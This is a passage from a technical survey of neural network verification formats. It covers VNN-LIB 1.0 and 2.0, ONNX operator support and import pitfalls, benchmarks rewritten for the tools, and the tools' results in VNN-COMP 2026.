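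Even so, only 11 of the 18 tools registered in 2022 took part. Brix and colleagues suspect that supporting the formats and the wide variety of benchmarks took more effort than many teams could spare. The variety of networks was probably the greater burden, but a larger property language would have added to the work.

The need for simplicity justifies leaving out features such as multiple networks. It is a weaker excuse for the missing grammar, because a small language needs only a short one. The following sketch covers the syntax of both files above and most of the common layouts:

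```
file        ::= declaration+ assertion+
declaration ::= (declare-const name Real)
assertion   ::= (assert condition)
condition   ::= (and condition+) | (or condition+)
              | (<= term term) | (>= term term)
term        ::= name | number | (+ term+) | (* number term)
```

Two more rules, for "name" and "number", would have settled whether X0, X_0-1 and -0.5 were allowed. A grammar cannot define the order of pixels or the direction of the property, because these are matters of meaning, but each can be defined in a sentence. Bak and colleagues had already written the sentence about direction in their 2021 report.

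## Reading ONNX files: which operators each tool accepts

VNN-LIB 1.0 files contain little more than bounds and comparisons. Network files are harder to read because ONNX has many operators, each with its own definition. ONNX Runtime, which executes ONNX models and which the competition uses as its reference, computes one output from one input, but a verifier works on a whole region of inputs. For every operator in the file, the verifier therefore needs a rule that turns bounds on the operator's inputs into bounds on its output. If one rule is missing, the verifier usually cannot analyse the network at all.

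### From the file to the bounds

An ONNX file can store the network f as a chain of three nodes. The last column gives the bounds for the small box, where x0 is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x1 is between 0 and 0.2.

| Operator | Weights | Result | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemm | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | x0 − x1 and x1 − x0 | [0.2, 0.6] and [−0.6, −0.2] |
| Relu | none | the same two values, with negatives set to 0 | [0.2, 0.6] and [0, 0] |
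| Gemm | (1, 1) | the sum of the two values | [0.2, 0.6] |

Gemm, short for general matrix multiplication, multiplies its input by a stored matrix and can add a stored list of numbers. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) explains that ONNX sorts nodes so that each node comes after the nodes whose results it uses. A node may have attributes, which are settings that adjust its operator.

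Gemm has an attribute that transposes the stored matrix before multiplying. An importer that ignored it would still get the first layer of f right, because that layer's matrix is symmetric. ACAS Xu's networks have six layers of 50 neurons, so the matrices between those layers are 50 by 50. If the importer ignored the attribute there, the dimensions would still match, and the verifier would analyse a different network without any error message.

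The importer also has to work out the shape of every tensor, a grid of numbers with any number of axes, before the verifier can apply its rules. The input of f has the shape 1 × 2, meaning one example with two numbers. *Verification*, part of the guide to the Lean library TorchLean, gives the interval rule for matrix multiplication. To find an output's lower bound, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by its input's lower bound and each negative weight by its input's upper bound, then adds the results. For x0 − x1, this gives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

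Two tools can both support Relu and still get very different results from it. The interval rule cannot settle the query "at least 1.5" on the larger box, where both inputs of f run from 0 to 1. CROWN, a widely used method, bounds each neuron by straight lines instead of by two numbers. Write a = x0 − x1 and b = x1 − x0, both of which lie between −1 and 1. On that interval the graph of ReLU never rises above the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so

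ReLU(a) ≤ (a + 1)/2  and  ReLU(b) ≤ (b + 1)/2

Adding the two gives f ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1. Since a + b is always 0, the output is at most 1, which proves the query unsat without splitting into cases. A tool's list of supported operators does not show which kind of rule the tool has for each one.

### Missing operators and changed definitions

The simplest failure occurs when a network contains an operator for which the tool has no rule. The competition's power-grid benchmark contains sines and cosines, and its traffic-sign networks contain Sign, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. A tool built for ReLU networks has to reject both, unless someone rewrites the networks using operators it supports.

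A tool may also support an operator but not the version used in the file. According to *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023), ONNX had 18 opsets by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates to its operators. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, changed its default behaviour in opset 13. If the input is a single example consisting of two rows of two zeros, the older definition treats all four zeros as one list and returns 0.25 for each, while the newer one handles each row separately and returns 0.5 for each. If an importer ignored the opset number, it would load an old file without an error, and the tool would analyse the wrong function.

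Rejecting an unfamiliar opset is safer. ONNX's converter can rewrite a file for another version, but the verifier then reads a different file from the one the benchmark's author supplied. Roy and colleagues want the solver to take the opset from the model file and report an error if a query combines models with different opsets. They also note that people sometimes don't record which ONNX version a verification task used.

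A file that loads successfully may still be invalid. According to ONNX's security documentation, loading a model does not run the ONNX checker, which has to be run separately. Even a model that passes validation may contain nodes that break the specification.

### Shapes that vary and networks that branch

Some operators produce outputs whose size depends on the network's input. Slice, for instance, cuts a section out of a tensor, and other nodes can compute where that section begins and ends. Suppose a network computes a number k and passes the first k values of a row to the next layer. If k can be 2 or 3 within the input box, the next layer receives two values for some inputs and three for others, and no single list of bounds describes both cases.

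Agate, a new verifier by DNNV's developer David Shriver, could not handle such operators when he entered it in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues reproduce his description, which says the tool otherwise supported most common ONNX operators. The restriction probably comes from JAX, the Python library Agate runs on, which normally needs to know the size of every array before it compiles a program.

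Residual connections skip layers and end in an addition that takes inputs from two places in the graph. A verifier cannot represent this addition if it stores a network as a list of layers that each read only the previous layer's output. For example, if an importer dropped the connection that carries x in r(x) = x + ReLU(−x), the verifier would analyse ReLU(−x) instead. At x = −1, ReLU(−x) is 1, but r(x) is 0.

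A verifier that accepts the connection still has to bound x + r(x). For x between −1 and 1, r(x) equals ReLU(x) and lies between 0 and 1. An interval rule that treats the two terms as unrelated adds [−1, 1] to [0, 1] and gets [−1, 2]. To get a tighter bound, the verifier has to account for both terms depending on the same x.

nnenum's team added "some support for residual connections" in 2026. Its list of benchmarks still leaves out CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, both of which use residual image classifiers. Their size could also be the reason, although nnenum did enter the much larger VGGNet16.

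### Axis order in NNV

NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University written in MATLAB, has two ways to import a network. On the route that NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* recommends, MATLAB's own importer reads the ONNX file and a function called matlab2nnv converts the result:

```
dlnet = importNetworkFromONNX('model.onnx', InputDataFormats='BCSS');
net = matlab2nnv(dlnet);
```

The other route uses NNV's own converter, onnx2nnv, which converts the ONNX file in one step. The recommended route benefits from MathWorks' work on the importer, but it involves two conversions, and either could change the network.

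The setting 'BCSS' labels the axes of the input. B stands for the batch (the number of examples), C for the channels, such as red, green and blue, and each S for a spatial direction. The user has to supply these labels because an ONNX file often does not record what its axes mean. For f, which takes two plain numbers, the right setting is 'BC'. A three-dimensional scan needs 'BCSSS'. The number of letters has to match the number of axes in the file, which can be misleading. If someone exports a network for five sensor readings with the input shape 1 × 1 × 1 × 5, the input has four axes and the importer treats it as an image.

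MATLAB usually puts an image's channels last, while ONNX image networks usually put them before the height and width. Take an image of two red pixels side by side. With the channels first, the file for the property lists both red values, then both green values, then both blue values:

1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0

An importer that reads the three colour values of each pixel together will make the first pixel yellow (1, 1, 0) and the second black (0, 0, 0). The number of values is right, so no error appears. If the property allows small changes to the image, the verifier will check changes to the wrong image. If the property allows every value to range from 0 to 1, the bounds are the same in either order, so testing the importer with such a property cannot reveal this mistake in them.

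NNV reads the VNN-LIB bounds separately and returns them as two flat lists, so the axis order has to be right for both the network and the bounds.

Axis mistakes can also occur inside the network. *TorchLean* describes one involving broadcasting, the automatic stretching of a small tensor to match a larger one. Suppose a layer should add 10 to the first score of every example and 0 to the second. If there are two examples with two scores each, a program that stretches the list [10, 0] along the wrong axis adds 10 to both scores of the first example and 0 to both scores of the second. Again the shapes fit, and the output looks plausible.

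### What the tools accepted in 2026

Some tools in the 2026 competition supported a narrow range of networks and functions, while others supported a very broad one. Bright's developers say it handled fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. α,β-CROWN's team lists support for pooling, residual connections, recurrent networks (which process sequences step by step), transformers, and functions such as tanh, sigmoid, sine and cosine. PyRAT's team lists similar network types, and functions including sigmoid, softmax and floor.

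Ladner and colleagues also count the benchmarks each tool took part in. The table compares their counts with the lists the teams supplied.

| Tool | Benchmarks counted | Team's own list |
|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 25 | all 30 |
| α,β-CROWN | 24 | all 30 |
| PyRAT | 24 | all 30 |
| NeuralSAT | 22 | all 24 in the regular track |
| n2v | 21 | all 30 |
| NNV | 19 | all 24 in the regular track, plus three named separately |
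| Agate | 18 | 17 |
| SuperSimple | 17 | all 30 |
| CORA | 13 | 19 |
| nnenum | 13 | 12 |
| ACT | 12 | 14 |
| Bright | 11 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 11 | 11 |

The two columns often disagree. The organisers leave a tool out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance, which may explain why some counts are lower than the teams' lists, but it cannot explain why Agate and nnenum each have one more benchmark than their teams listed. The organisers also say these statistics cover the regular track, which has 24 benchmarks, yet Vibecheck's count is 25. Small differences between the counts therefore mean little.

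Even accurate counts would be a poor measure of operator support. SobolBox shares last place, although it needs no bounding rules because it only runs the network at chosen points. One of its limits is that its method of choosing points works for at most 21,201 inputs, and VGGNet16 has 150,528. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, but their counts are 17 and 24. They probably accept many of the same operators, and much of the gap likely comes from SuperSimple's deliberately simple search.

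Teams also choose which benchmarks to enter. NeuralSAT's developers listed only the regular track. Bright's developers entered 11 benchmarks and solved 2,048 instances, more than NNV solved across 19 benchmarks. Bright's list includes CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose networks have residual connections, so the developers' short description may understate what Bright can read. None of these figures replaces a direct list of supported operators, such as the one Shriver and colleagues compiled for DNNV in 2021.

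Vibecheck accepts the most operators, although its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It doesn't appear in the organisers' table of incorrect results. This suggests that a research group no longer needs years to add rules for many operators, at least if it already knows the field well.

### No formal semantics

ONNX describes its operators mainly in ordinary language rather than with a formal semantics. For example, it defines MatMul, its plain matrix multiplication, as behaving like the function of that name in the Python library NumPy. *Implementation of airborne ML models* judges ONNX less harshly than Roy and colleagues do. It credits ONNX with a mathematical semantics that meets the first of its objectives "more or less". That is enough for most people who write an importer, but not enough to prove the importer correct.

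ONNX also does not specify the order in which a program adds numbers. The order makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. For example, computing 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because the first sum rounds to 100,000,000, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. The competition uses one fixed version of ONNX Runtime as the reference, which makes its results repeatable but does not define the "true" output.

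In 2024 a working group began to develop a Safety-Related Profile for ONNX, a subset of the standard with precise definitions. Cordeiro and colleagues called the effort "still embryonic" in January 2025. The group, also known as SONNX, had announced no release date as of 2026, according to Roy and colleagues, but it has begun to present its work. DATE's *SONNX*, the programme entry for a talk at a 2026 electronic design conference, announces initial results from Eric Jenn of the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry. Critical Software, a company in the group, reports that SAIV 2026, the symposium that hosted the verification competition, accepted some of its research on formal methods for machine learning.

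Developers could test their importers against the definitions in a finished profile. However, a subset of ONNX may leave out operators that current benchmarks use, and verifier teams would still have to implement the definitions correctly.

### Checking the converted network in Lean

*TorchLean* defines the operators itself, inside Lean. It represents a network as a graph whose meaning is defined in Lean's logic. The shape of each tensor is part of its type, so Lean rejects layers whose shapes don't match. Broadcasting must be written as an explicit step.

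To import competition problems, a Python script converts their ONNX and VNN-LIB files into a small JSON bundle. TorchLean's *MnistFcVerify* describes the bundle's two files, one with the network's weights and one with the instances. A Lean program reads them, recomputes the bounds and accepts an instance as unsat if the bounds rule out every counterexample. Otherwise the instance remains undecided, because this check cannot establish sat.

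The developers tried this on 30 instances with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Interval bounds proved none of them, the linear bounds computed in Lean proved 6, and an outside program that also optimises the lines proved 13. TorchLean's guide separates what Lean has proved, what it has checked and what the user assumes. Under that scheme, the outside program's seven additional results are assumptions until Lean has replayed the bounds, after which they count as checked.

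### What still has to be trusted

Lean's check begins after the Python script has finished. If the script swapped the rows and columns of a matrix, Lean's check would still be valid, but it would apply to the wrong network. *TorchLean* states that a successful result concerns the graph in Lean and does not certify the exporter. The advantage is that others can read the small conversion script and inspect its output, whereas most verifiers convert the network inside their own code.

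Exporting a network to ONNX may also introduce an error. Some exporters run the original program once and record the operations it performs. Suppose a developer writes f as "if x0 is larger than x1, return x0 − x1, otherwise return x1 − x0". An exporter that runs f on (0.5, 0.1) may record only x0 − x1. The exported network is correct throughout the small box, where x0 is always larger, but at (0, 1) it returns −1 instead of 1. Neither Lean nor any other verifier can detect this error from the exported file.

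The digit network result also assumes that the computer's arithmetic behaves as expected, because the Lean program uses fast floating-point numbers whose behaviour Lean's proof-checking core cannot examine. TorchLean has a slower, fully defined version of 32-bit arithmetic for cases where this matters. Results from outside solvers may also have to be trusted. TorchLean's *Verification Certificates* explains that when α,β-CROWN splits a problem and exports the pieces, Lean checks that the pieces fit together and meet the stated conditions, but relies on the solver's numerical bounds unless a separate check recomputes them.

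Verifier teams can catch many import errors without a proof assistant by running the imported network and the original file on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. A few random inputs would expose most swapped matrices and misplaced axes. ACT, another tool in the 2026 competition, checks whether the network's outputs on sampled inputs fall within the bounds ACT computed, and an output outside the bounds reveals a bug. This test can detect a misread file only if the sampled runs use the original ONNX file, because runs of the misread copy would agree with bounds computed from it.

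## Benchmarks rewritten to fit the formats

VNN-LIB 1.0 could only bound the inputs and outputs of a single network, and many tools accepted only common kinds of layers. When a problem did not fit, benchmark authors usually changed the network file, because ONNX can express far more than VNN-LIB 1.0. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the benchmark authors' accounts of these changes. Some rewrites preserve the original network's function and add to it, while others replace the network with a different one, so a proof about the replacement does not carry over to the original.

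### Moving the property into the network

The LinearizeNN benchmark concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The benchmark approximates the network with linear formulas, each covering its own region of inputs. The task is to verify that the network's output in each region stays within a margin of that region's formula. The permitted output therefore depends on the input, but the competition's files put separate conditions on inputs and outputs.

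The function f from the first section shows the problem. On the small box, where f equals x0 − x1, suppose someone approximates it by x0 − 0.1 and claims that the error is always less than 0.15. The claim is true, because the error is 0.1 − x1, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. But it can't be proved from the output ranges alone, since f runs from 0.2 to 0.6 and the approximation from 0.3 to 0.5, which would allow an error of 0.3.

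The authors of LinearizeNN added a skip connection that carries the inputs to the end of the network, and a linear layer that combines them with the output. For f, the extended network would compute

g(x0, x1) = f(x0, x1) − x0 + 0.1

and the query would ask whether g can be at least 0.15 or at most −0.15. This fits VNN-LIB 1.0, and the answer is unsat.

The cGAN benchmark handles a similar comparison without such a layer. One network generates an image of a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The benchmark joins the two networks, and each property file sets a small range of requested distances and a slightly larger range of permitted estimates. If the request lies between 9.9 and 10.1 metres and the estimate must lie between 9.5 and 10.5, a proof guarantees an error of at most 0.6 metres, although the permitted estimates extend only 0.5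 metres from the centre.

The property in ml4acopf uses the sine function, which VNN-LIB lacks. The network predicts how to run a power grid for a given demand, and the benchmark checks whether its predictions violate physical and technical limits. A simplified formula for the power flowing through a line is 10 · sin(θ), where θ is the difference between the voltage angles at its ends. If the network predicts values of θ between 0.1 and 0.2, the flow lies between about 1.00 and 1.99, so it respects a limit of 2. The benchmark appends a second component to the network to compute the violations, in this example ReLU(10 · sin(θ) − 2). The property file then only has to compare the violation with a tolerance.

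For this one line, the benchmark could instead have required θ to stay below about 0.201, a limit found by solving the formula by hand. That no longer works once the voltages vary too, because the limit on θ then depends on them. The original prediction network uses only matrix multiplications and ReLU, but the appended component adds sigmoid, quadratic and trigonometric functions, which a tool must support to enter the benchmark. A tool would still have to handle the sine if VNN-LIB could express it, so the rewrite only moved this difficulty into the network. The rewrite also made the property file much less informative, because anyone who wants to know which grid limits a verifier has checked must now read the ONNX graph.

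The cersyve benchmark moves even more of the problem into the network. It covers safety certificates, which are networks that mark a set of a controlled system's states as safe. One property, forward invariance, means that a system starting in this set stays in it. Checking it requires the certificate, the controller and a model of how the system moves. Suppose the state is a number x, the controller applies −0.5x, and the next state is x plus that amount, or 0.5x. Let the certificate be V(x) = |x| − 1, where a value of 0 or less means safe. A merged network can output both V(x) and V(0.5x), and the query is satisfiable if some state makes the first at most 0 and the second at least 0.1. The answer is unsat, because |x| ≤ 1 implies |0.5x| ≤ 0.5, so V(0.5x) is at most −0.5.

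If whoever merged the parts got the controller's sign wrong, the next state would be 1.5x. The query would be sat, for instance at x = 0.8, where the certificate's next value is 0.2. The verifier's result would be correct for the file it received, and the property file would contain no evidence of the mistake.

The description of cersyve lists nine control tasks with two models each, 18 in all, but the competition's statistics list 12 networks and 12 instances. Three tools solved all 12 instances and found six unsat and six sat. These results would fit six tasks in which the first version of the certificate fails and the fine-tuned version holds, although the description does not include the answers.

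In LSNC-ReLU, the α,β-CROWN team avoided trigonometric functions by training a small ReLU network to approximate the motion of a quadrotor drone and using it in place of the equations of motion. More tools can read the resulting benchmark, but a proof of stability applies only to the network. Extending the proof to the equations would also require a bound on the network's approximation error.

### Comparing a network with itself

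Some properties compare two runs of the same network. For example, a developer may require that f(a, b) = f(b, a), so that the order of the inputs does not matter. A 1.0 file can describe only one run, so both have to go into one network:

h(a, b) = f(a, b) − f(b, a)

For f(x0, x1) = ReLU(x0 − x1) + ReLU(x1 − x0), this gives

h(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(a − b)

The merged network has two inputs, four hidden neurons and one output. Its first matrix contains the weights of f twice, the second time with the columns swapped. Its last layer adds the first two neurons and subtracts the other two. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the property file is:

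```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

(assert (and (>= X_0 0.0) (<= X_0 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X_1 0.0) (<= X_1 1.0)))

(assert (or
    (and (>= Y_0 0.01))
    (and (<= Y_0 -0.01))
))
```

The file defines a violation as a difference of at least 0.01 between the two outputs. A test for any nonzero difference could report a violation merely because the two halves round differently.

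The correct answer is unsat because the four terms cancel. If training had produced 1.1 · ReLU(x0 − x1) + ReLU(x1 − x0), the answer would be sat. At a = 1 and b = 0, the first run gives 1.1 and the second gives 1, so h is 0.1.

The unsat case can be surprisingly hard for a verifier to prove. Interval arithmetic puts each half of h between 0 and 2, so h is between −2 and 2. The linear bounds from the previous section put each half between 0 and 1, so h is still between −1 and 1. The proof requires splitting the problem into cases. Where a ≥ b, both halves equal a − b, and elsewhere both equal b − a, so h is 0 everywhere. These two cases are enough, but a tool that splits on each of the four neurons separately may have to consider up to 16 combinations, most of which cannot occur.

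### What a merged file hides

VNN-LIB 2.0 can state the same query with two declared networks and mark them as the same model. The merged file contains only one larger network, and Roy and colleagues object that the solver can then no longer share bounds between the copies. In the example, swapping the inputs maps the square of permitted inputs onto itself, so every bound for a neuron in the first copy also holds for the corresponding neuron in the second. A solver that used this symmetry could compute the bounds once. Merging two copies of a network the size of ACAS Xu, which has 300 hidden neurons, produces a network with 600 and squares the number of possible combinations of active and inactive neurons.

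A solver might detect the repetition by comparing weights. This is easy in h but harder after an exporter has merged or reordered layers. A file with two slightly different networks would need a different method.

The merged file also differs from the file that the developer deploys. A user who verifies a single network can confirm that the verified and deployed files are identical, but a user who verifies h also has to trust the script that built it. If the script failed to swap the inputs, h would compute f(a, b) − f(a, b), which is 0 for every network, and any correct verifier would "prove" that f is symmetric even when it isn't. For a network that isn't symmetric, the user could catch this mistake by running the original file on a few pairs in both orders and comparing the differences with h's outputs. Someone also has to rebuild the merged file every time the developer retrains the network.

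Verifiers can merge networks and properties internally instead. Agate, for example, turns an ONNX file and a property into one model that expresses the whole query. The transformation can still contain bugs, but they don't affect other tools because the shared files remain as the benchmark's author supplied them.

### Reshaping networks for the tools

In other benchmarks the property was simple enough but the network was not. TLL Verify Bench contains two-level lattice networks, which compute the largest of several minimums of linear functions. A very simple example is f itself, the larger of x0 − x1 and x1 − x0. The natural way to draw such a network is as several parallel paths, but many tools read only fully connected networks. James Ferlez, who proposed the benchmark, therefore stacked the paths into wide layers. If two paths use the weight matrices A and B at some layer, the stacked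 layer uses

```
A  0
0  B
```

where each 0 is a block of zeros. The zeros stop the paths from influencing each other, so the function does not change. But the file grows quickly. With 64 paths of equal width, only one block in 64 would contain the original weights. The benchmark's largest networks have 67 million parameters, even though they compute functions of just two inputs.

Ferlez wanted to compare general verifiers with algorithms designed for lattice networks. Stacking may put the general tools at a disadvantage, since most multiplications in a tool that does not exploit zeros will be by zero. But without stacking, many of these tools could not have taken part.

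The NN4Sys benchmark includes learned indexes, which predict where a database stores a key. A learned index can consist of a tree of networks, in which the first network uses the key to select one of several others to make the final prediction. Verifiers did not support this selection step, or handled it poorly, so NN4Sys replaces the tree with one larger, newly trained network. The larger network and the tree may predict different positions for the same key, so a proof that the larger network is never more than 100 positions off does not apply to the tree. The benchmark therefore tests verifiers on a realistic task but does not certify the original index.

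Only two of NN4Sys's eleven networks are learned indexes. The others estimate how many records a database query will return or choose the quality of a video stream. Some of their properties require a larger input to produce a larger output. If the two inputs being compared may both vary, a VNN-LIB 1.0 file can express such a property only when the two runs are merged into one network, as in the symmetry example.

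The α,β-CROWN team replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation in its vision transformers (ViTs) before training them. Layer normalisation, which standard transformers use, subtracts the mean of the current values and divides by their spread, so a verifier has to bound a division whose divisor depends on the input. It turns both (1, 3), with mean 2 and spread 1, and (2, 6), with mean 4 and spread 2, into (−1, 1). After training, batch normalisation uses a stored mean and spread instead. If these are 2 and 1, (1, 3) still becomes (−1, 1), but (2, 6) becomes (0, 4). This step is linear, so a verifier can handle it exactly, but the network is no longer a standard transformer.

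The team also made the networks small, with two or three layers and three attention heads. The networks classify about 60% of the test images correctly. They still use attention, so the benchmark tests whether tools can handle it, but success here is weak evidence that a tool can handle transformers of ordinary size.

The team created another problem by removing images for which an attack found a counterexample or that simple bounds could verify. ACT answered unsat on all 200 remaining instances in 2026, while α,β-CROWN did so on 123. No tool found a counterexample, so the results cannot show whether ACT's additional answers are correct. The benchmark's authors warn that this version may not reveal soundness errors.

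### Writing the property in a higher-level language

Benchmark authors made most of these changes by hand or with scripts written for a single benchmark. A compiler could instead generate the low-level files from a readable property. Cordeiro and colleagues present two languages with this aim, CAISAR and Vehicle. CAISAR's language is based on WhyML, a language for verifying ordinary programs, and the platform can send one specification to many different solvers. Vehicle has a richer type system, which can detect an input of the wrong size before verification starts. It can also pass results to the proof assistant Agda for proofs about a larger system, but it connects to far fewer solvers.

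Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, describe how Vehicle's compiler works. In the paper's core language, the symmetry property would look roughly like this:

```
forall (x : Tensor Real [2]) .
    f([x[0], x[1]]) == f([x[1], x[0]])
```

The compiler first negates the property. It then replaces each use of f with new variables for that run's inputs and output, and records how the inputs relate to x. It then eliminates x, because a VNN-LIB query may contain only the networks' own variables. The resulting query describes two runs in which each run's first input equals the other's second input, and the outputs differ. If the compiler can show that two runs have identical inputs, it removes one of them. For example, f appears twice in the property "f(a) is above 0 and below 1", but the query needs only one run.

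Vehicle users can also write normalisation into the property, so they don't have to convert values by hand. With the mean of 20,000 feet and range of 60,000 used earlier for ACAS Xu, the compiler would turn "at least 55,947.69 feet" into an input of at least about 0.599. Daggitt and colleagues compiled all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in about half a second. For robustness and monotonicity, compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs, which they varied between 100 and 6,000. These times don't include running the solver.

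The two papers disagree about what CAISAR can do, although Matthew Daggitt is an author of both. Cordeiro and colleagues write that it can handle specifications with several networks. Daggitt and colleagues list it among tools whose specifications may contain only one use of one network. The papers may refer to different versions of CAISAR, or one may refer to several networks in a file and the other to several in a formula, but neither explains the difference.

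A better source language could not remove the limits of VNN-LIB 1.0. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the format could not compare several runs without special tooling. A compiler that produced 1.0 files would itself have had to build a merged network like h. This would have prevented some manual mistakes, but the solver would still have received a network that nobody deploys. Daggitt and colleagues therefore generate VNN-LIB 2.0, but the part of 2.0 that their paper uses has no way to mark two declared networks as the same model, so a solver might still fail to detect this.

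Vehicle rejects properties that mix "for every" and "there exists", such as "for every position there is a speed at which the network advises a turn", because solvers accept only questions about existence. It must also recover the user's variables from the network's inputs, so it allows only transformations that its equation solver can reverse.

### The case for rewriting

A benchmark author has to rewrite a network only once, whereas a new language feature requires work from every verifier team. This was a strong argument for rewriting benchmarks while the tools still had trouble with the basic formats. nnenum, which specialises in ReLU networks, entered LinearizeNN, NN4Sys and TLL Verify Bench in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, nine tools, including Bright, which supports only a narrow range of networks, solved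 all 60 LinearizeNN instances. None of them needed a property file that could compare inputs with outputs.

Rewritten benchmarks also attracted more tools than those available only in VNN-LIB 2.0, but this is weaker evidence than it seems:

| Benchmarks in 2026 | Track | Tools in the results |
|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN, cersyve, TLL Verify Bench | regular | 12 each |
| ml4acopf, NN4Sys | regular | 9 each |
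| ViT | regular | 6 |
| four benchmarks with only 2.0 files | extended | 2 to 5 |
| two benchmarks with 1.0 and 2.0 files | extended | 4 and 5 |

The last row suggests that much of the gap is due to the extended track rather than the new format. Fewer teams entered that track, and its two benchmarks with 1.0 files did no better than most of its benchmarks without them.

Whether a rewrite is acceptable also depends on what the benchmark is for. NN4Sys replaced a tree of networks, which hardly matters for ranking verifiers as long as every tool receives the same replacement. But an engineer who wants to certify the original database index needs a proof about the tree. If a rewrite is meant to preserve the function, authors can let others check it by publishing the code that performed it, as Ferlez did for the stacked lattice networks.

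## VNN-LIB 2.0: grammar, types and semantics

Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia announced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB on 14 December 2025. The announcement lists a formal grammar, a formal semantics, a command-line interface and several parsers. Roy and colleagues, including Daggitt, set out the theory behind the standard in May 2026.

Version 1.0 left the syntax, types and meaning of a query undefined. The syntax was the easiest to fix because the language is small. The meaning was harder to define because it depends on what the network file computes, and ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. If the VNN-LIB standard defined every ONNX operator, it would need a new version for each ONNX release.

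Roy and colleagues instead list what a definition of ONNX must contain, without supplying one. They call this list a network theory, written Ψ. The standard defines each query in terms of Ψ, treating Ψ as a parameter. Supplying a Ψ for a particular version of ONNX completes the definition of the query language for that version.

### What a network theory contains

A network theory first has to fix the basic objects that a query refers to.

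| Item | In ONNX | Example for the network f |
|---|---|---|
| Element types | float32, float64, int32 and others | float32 |
| Tensors | stored grids of numbers | the input (0.55, 0), with shape 1 × 2 |
| Models | .onnx files | the file with two Gemm nodes and a Relu |
| Node outputs | names of values inside the graph | the name of the Relu node's result |
| Final outputs | the graph's list of outputs | one tensor with shape 1 × 1 |

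It also needs rules for answering five yes-or-no questions, which logicians call typing judgements. The first is whether a written number belongs to an element type. For example, 1.1 should count as a float64 but not as an int32. The second is whether a tensor has a given element type and shape, and the third is whether a model takes and returns tensors of given types. The fourth is whether a model contains a node output with a given name and type. The fifth is whether two models are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same graph structure but possibly different weights.

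Finally, the theory must give these objects a mathematical meaning. It assigns each element type a set of values (for float32, all 32-bit floating-point numbers) and each stored tensor a mathematical tensor. It defines comparison and arithmetic, including how "+" rounds. It also gives the function that each model computes at each node output. For f's final output, this function maps x0 and x1 to ReLU(x0 − x1) + ReLU(x1 − x0), computed with 32-bit floating-point rounding.

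Defining these model functions is by far the largest task, because it covers every operator. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of convolution, which ONNX's documentation explained in one sentence in September 2024: "The convolution operator consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". For details of some other operators, the documentation referred readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow. Anyone writing a network theory would have to replace such descriptions with formulas.

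The definition of Ψ is not specific to ONNX. Roy and colleagues point out that someone could write a theory for PyTorch's own model files, but they expect the field to stay with ONNX.

### One query file, several opsets

Each ONNX opset has its own network theory, while the VNN-LIB standard stays the same. For example, opset 13 changed softmax. Suppose a network consists of a single softmax, and a query fixes its inputs at two rows of two zeros and requires the first output to be at least 0.4. The query is unsat under a theory for opset 12, where every output is 0.25, and sat under a theory for opset 13, where every output is 0.5.

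The query file is identical in both cases. It contains no opset number because the solver is supposed to read that number from the model file and choose the theory to match. Publishing only the query file and the answer therefore leaves out part of the problem.

### The parts of a query

A 2.0 file consists of a version line, one or more network declarations, and the assertions, in that order. The version line contains the keyword "vnnlib-version" and the two parts of the version number, which lets a tool recognise a file written for a different version. The queries below leave it out, as several of Roy and colleagues' printed examples do. For f, the query "output at least 0.5" on the small box looks like this:

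```
(declare-network f
    (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
    (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.4) (<= X[0,0] 0.6)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 0.0) (<= X[0,1] 0.2)))

(assert (>= Y[0,0] 0.5))
```

The name f links the declaration to a model file when the user starts the solver. X and Y are now names the author chooses. Each declaration gives an element type and a shape, and X[0,1] means row 0, column 1. Authors no longer have to flatten a grid into a list, which removes the disagreement about pixel order.

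The grammar also settles notations that 1.0 tools disagreed on. X0 and X_0 are both valid names, X_0-1 is not, -0.5 is a valid number, and if-then-else is not part of the language. Some common 1.0 layouts are now errors. For example, an "and" must contain at least two conditions, so the alternative "(and (>= Y_1 Y_0))" from the earlier robustness file would need rewriting even if Y_1 and Y_0 were declared. One of Roy and colleagues' examples calls a network "f-copy", although their printed rule for names, which has no counterpart in 1.0, allows only letters, digits and underscores.

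The files are somewhat shorter. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, one declaration replaces 784, but the file still needs 1,568 bounds because an assertion can refer only to single elements of a tensor.

An assertion can combine inputs and outputs, which makes some of the rewritten benchmarks unnecessary. In the LinearizeNN example, the claim was that x0 − 0.1 approximates f with an error of less than 0.15. Instead of adding a skip connection to the network, the author can replace the last line of the query above with:

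```
(assert (or
    (>= (- Y[0,0] X[0,0]) 0.05)
    (<= (- Y[0,0] X[0,0]) -0.25)))
```

On the small box, f − x0 equals −x1, which lies between −0.2 and 0. Neither alternative can hold, so the query is unsat.

### Declarations that do not depend on the model's names

A network declaration describes only the network's inputs and outputs. It places no conditions on the layers in between and need not use the names in the ONNX file. Roy and colleagues chose this design so that a benchmark's queries would still work if re-exporting the model renamed its nodes.

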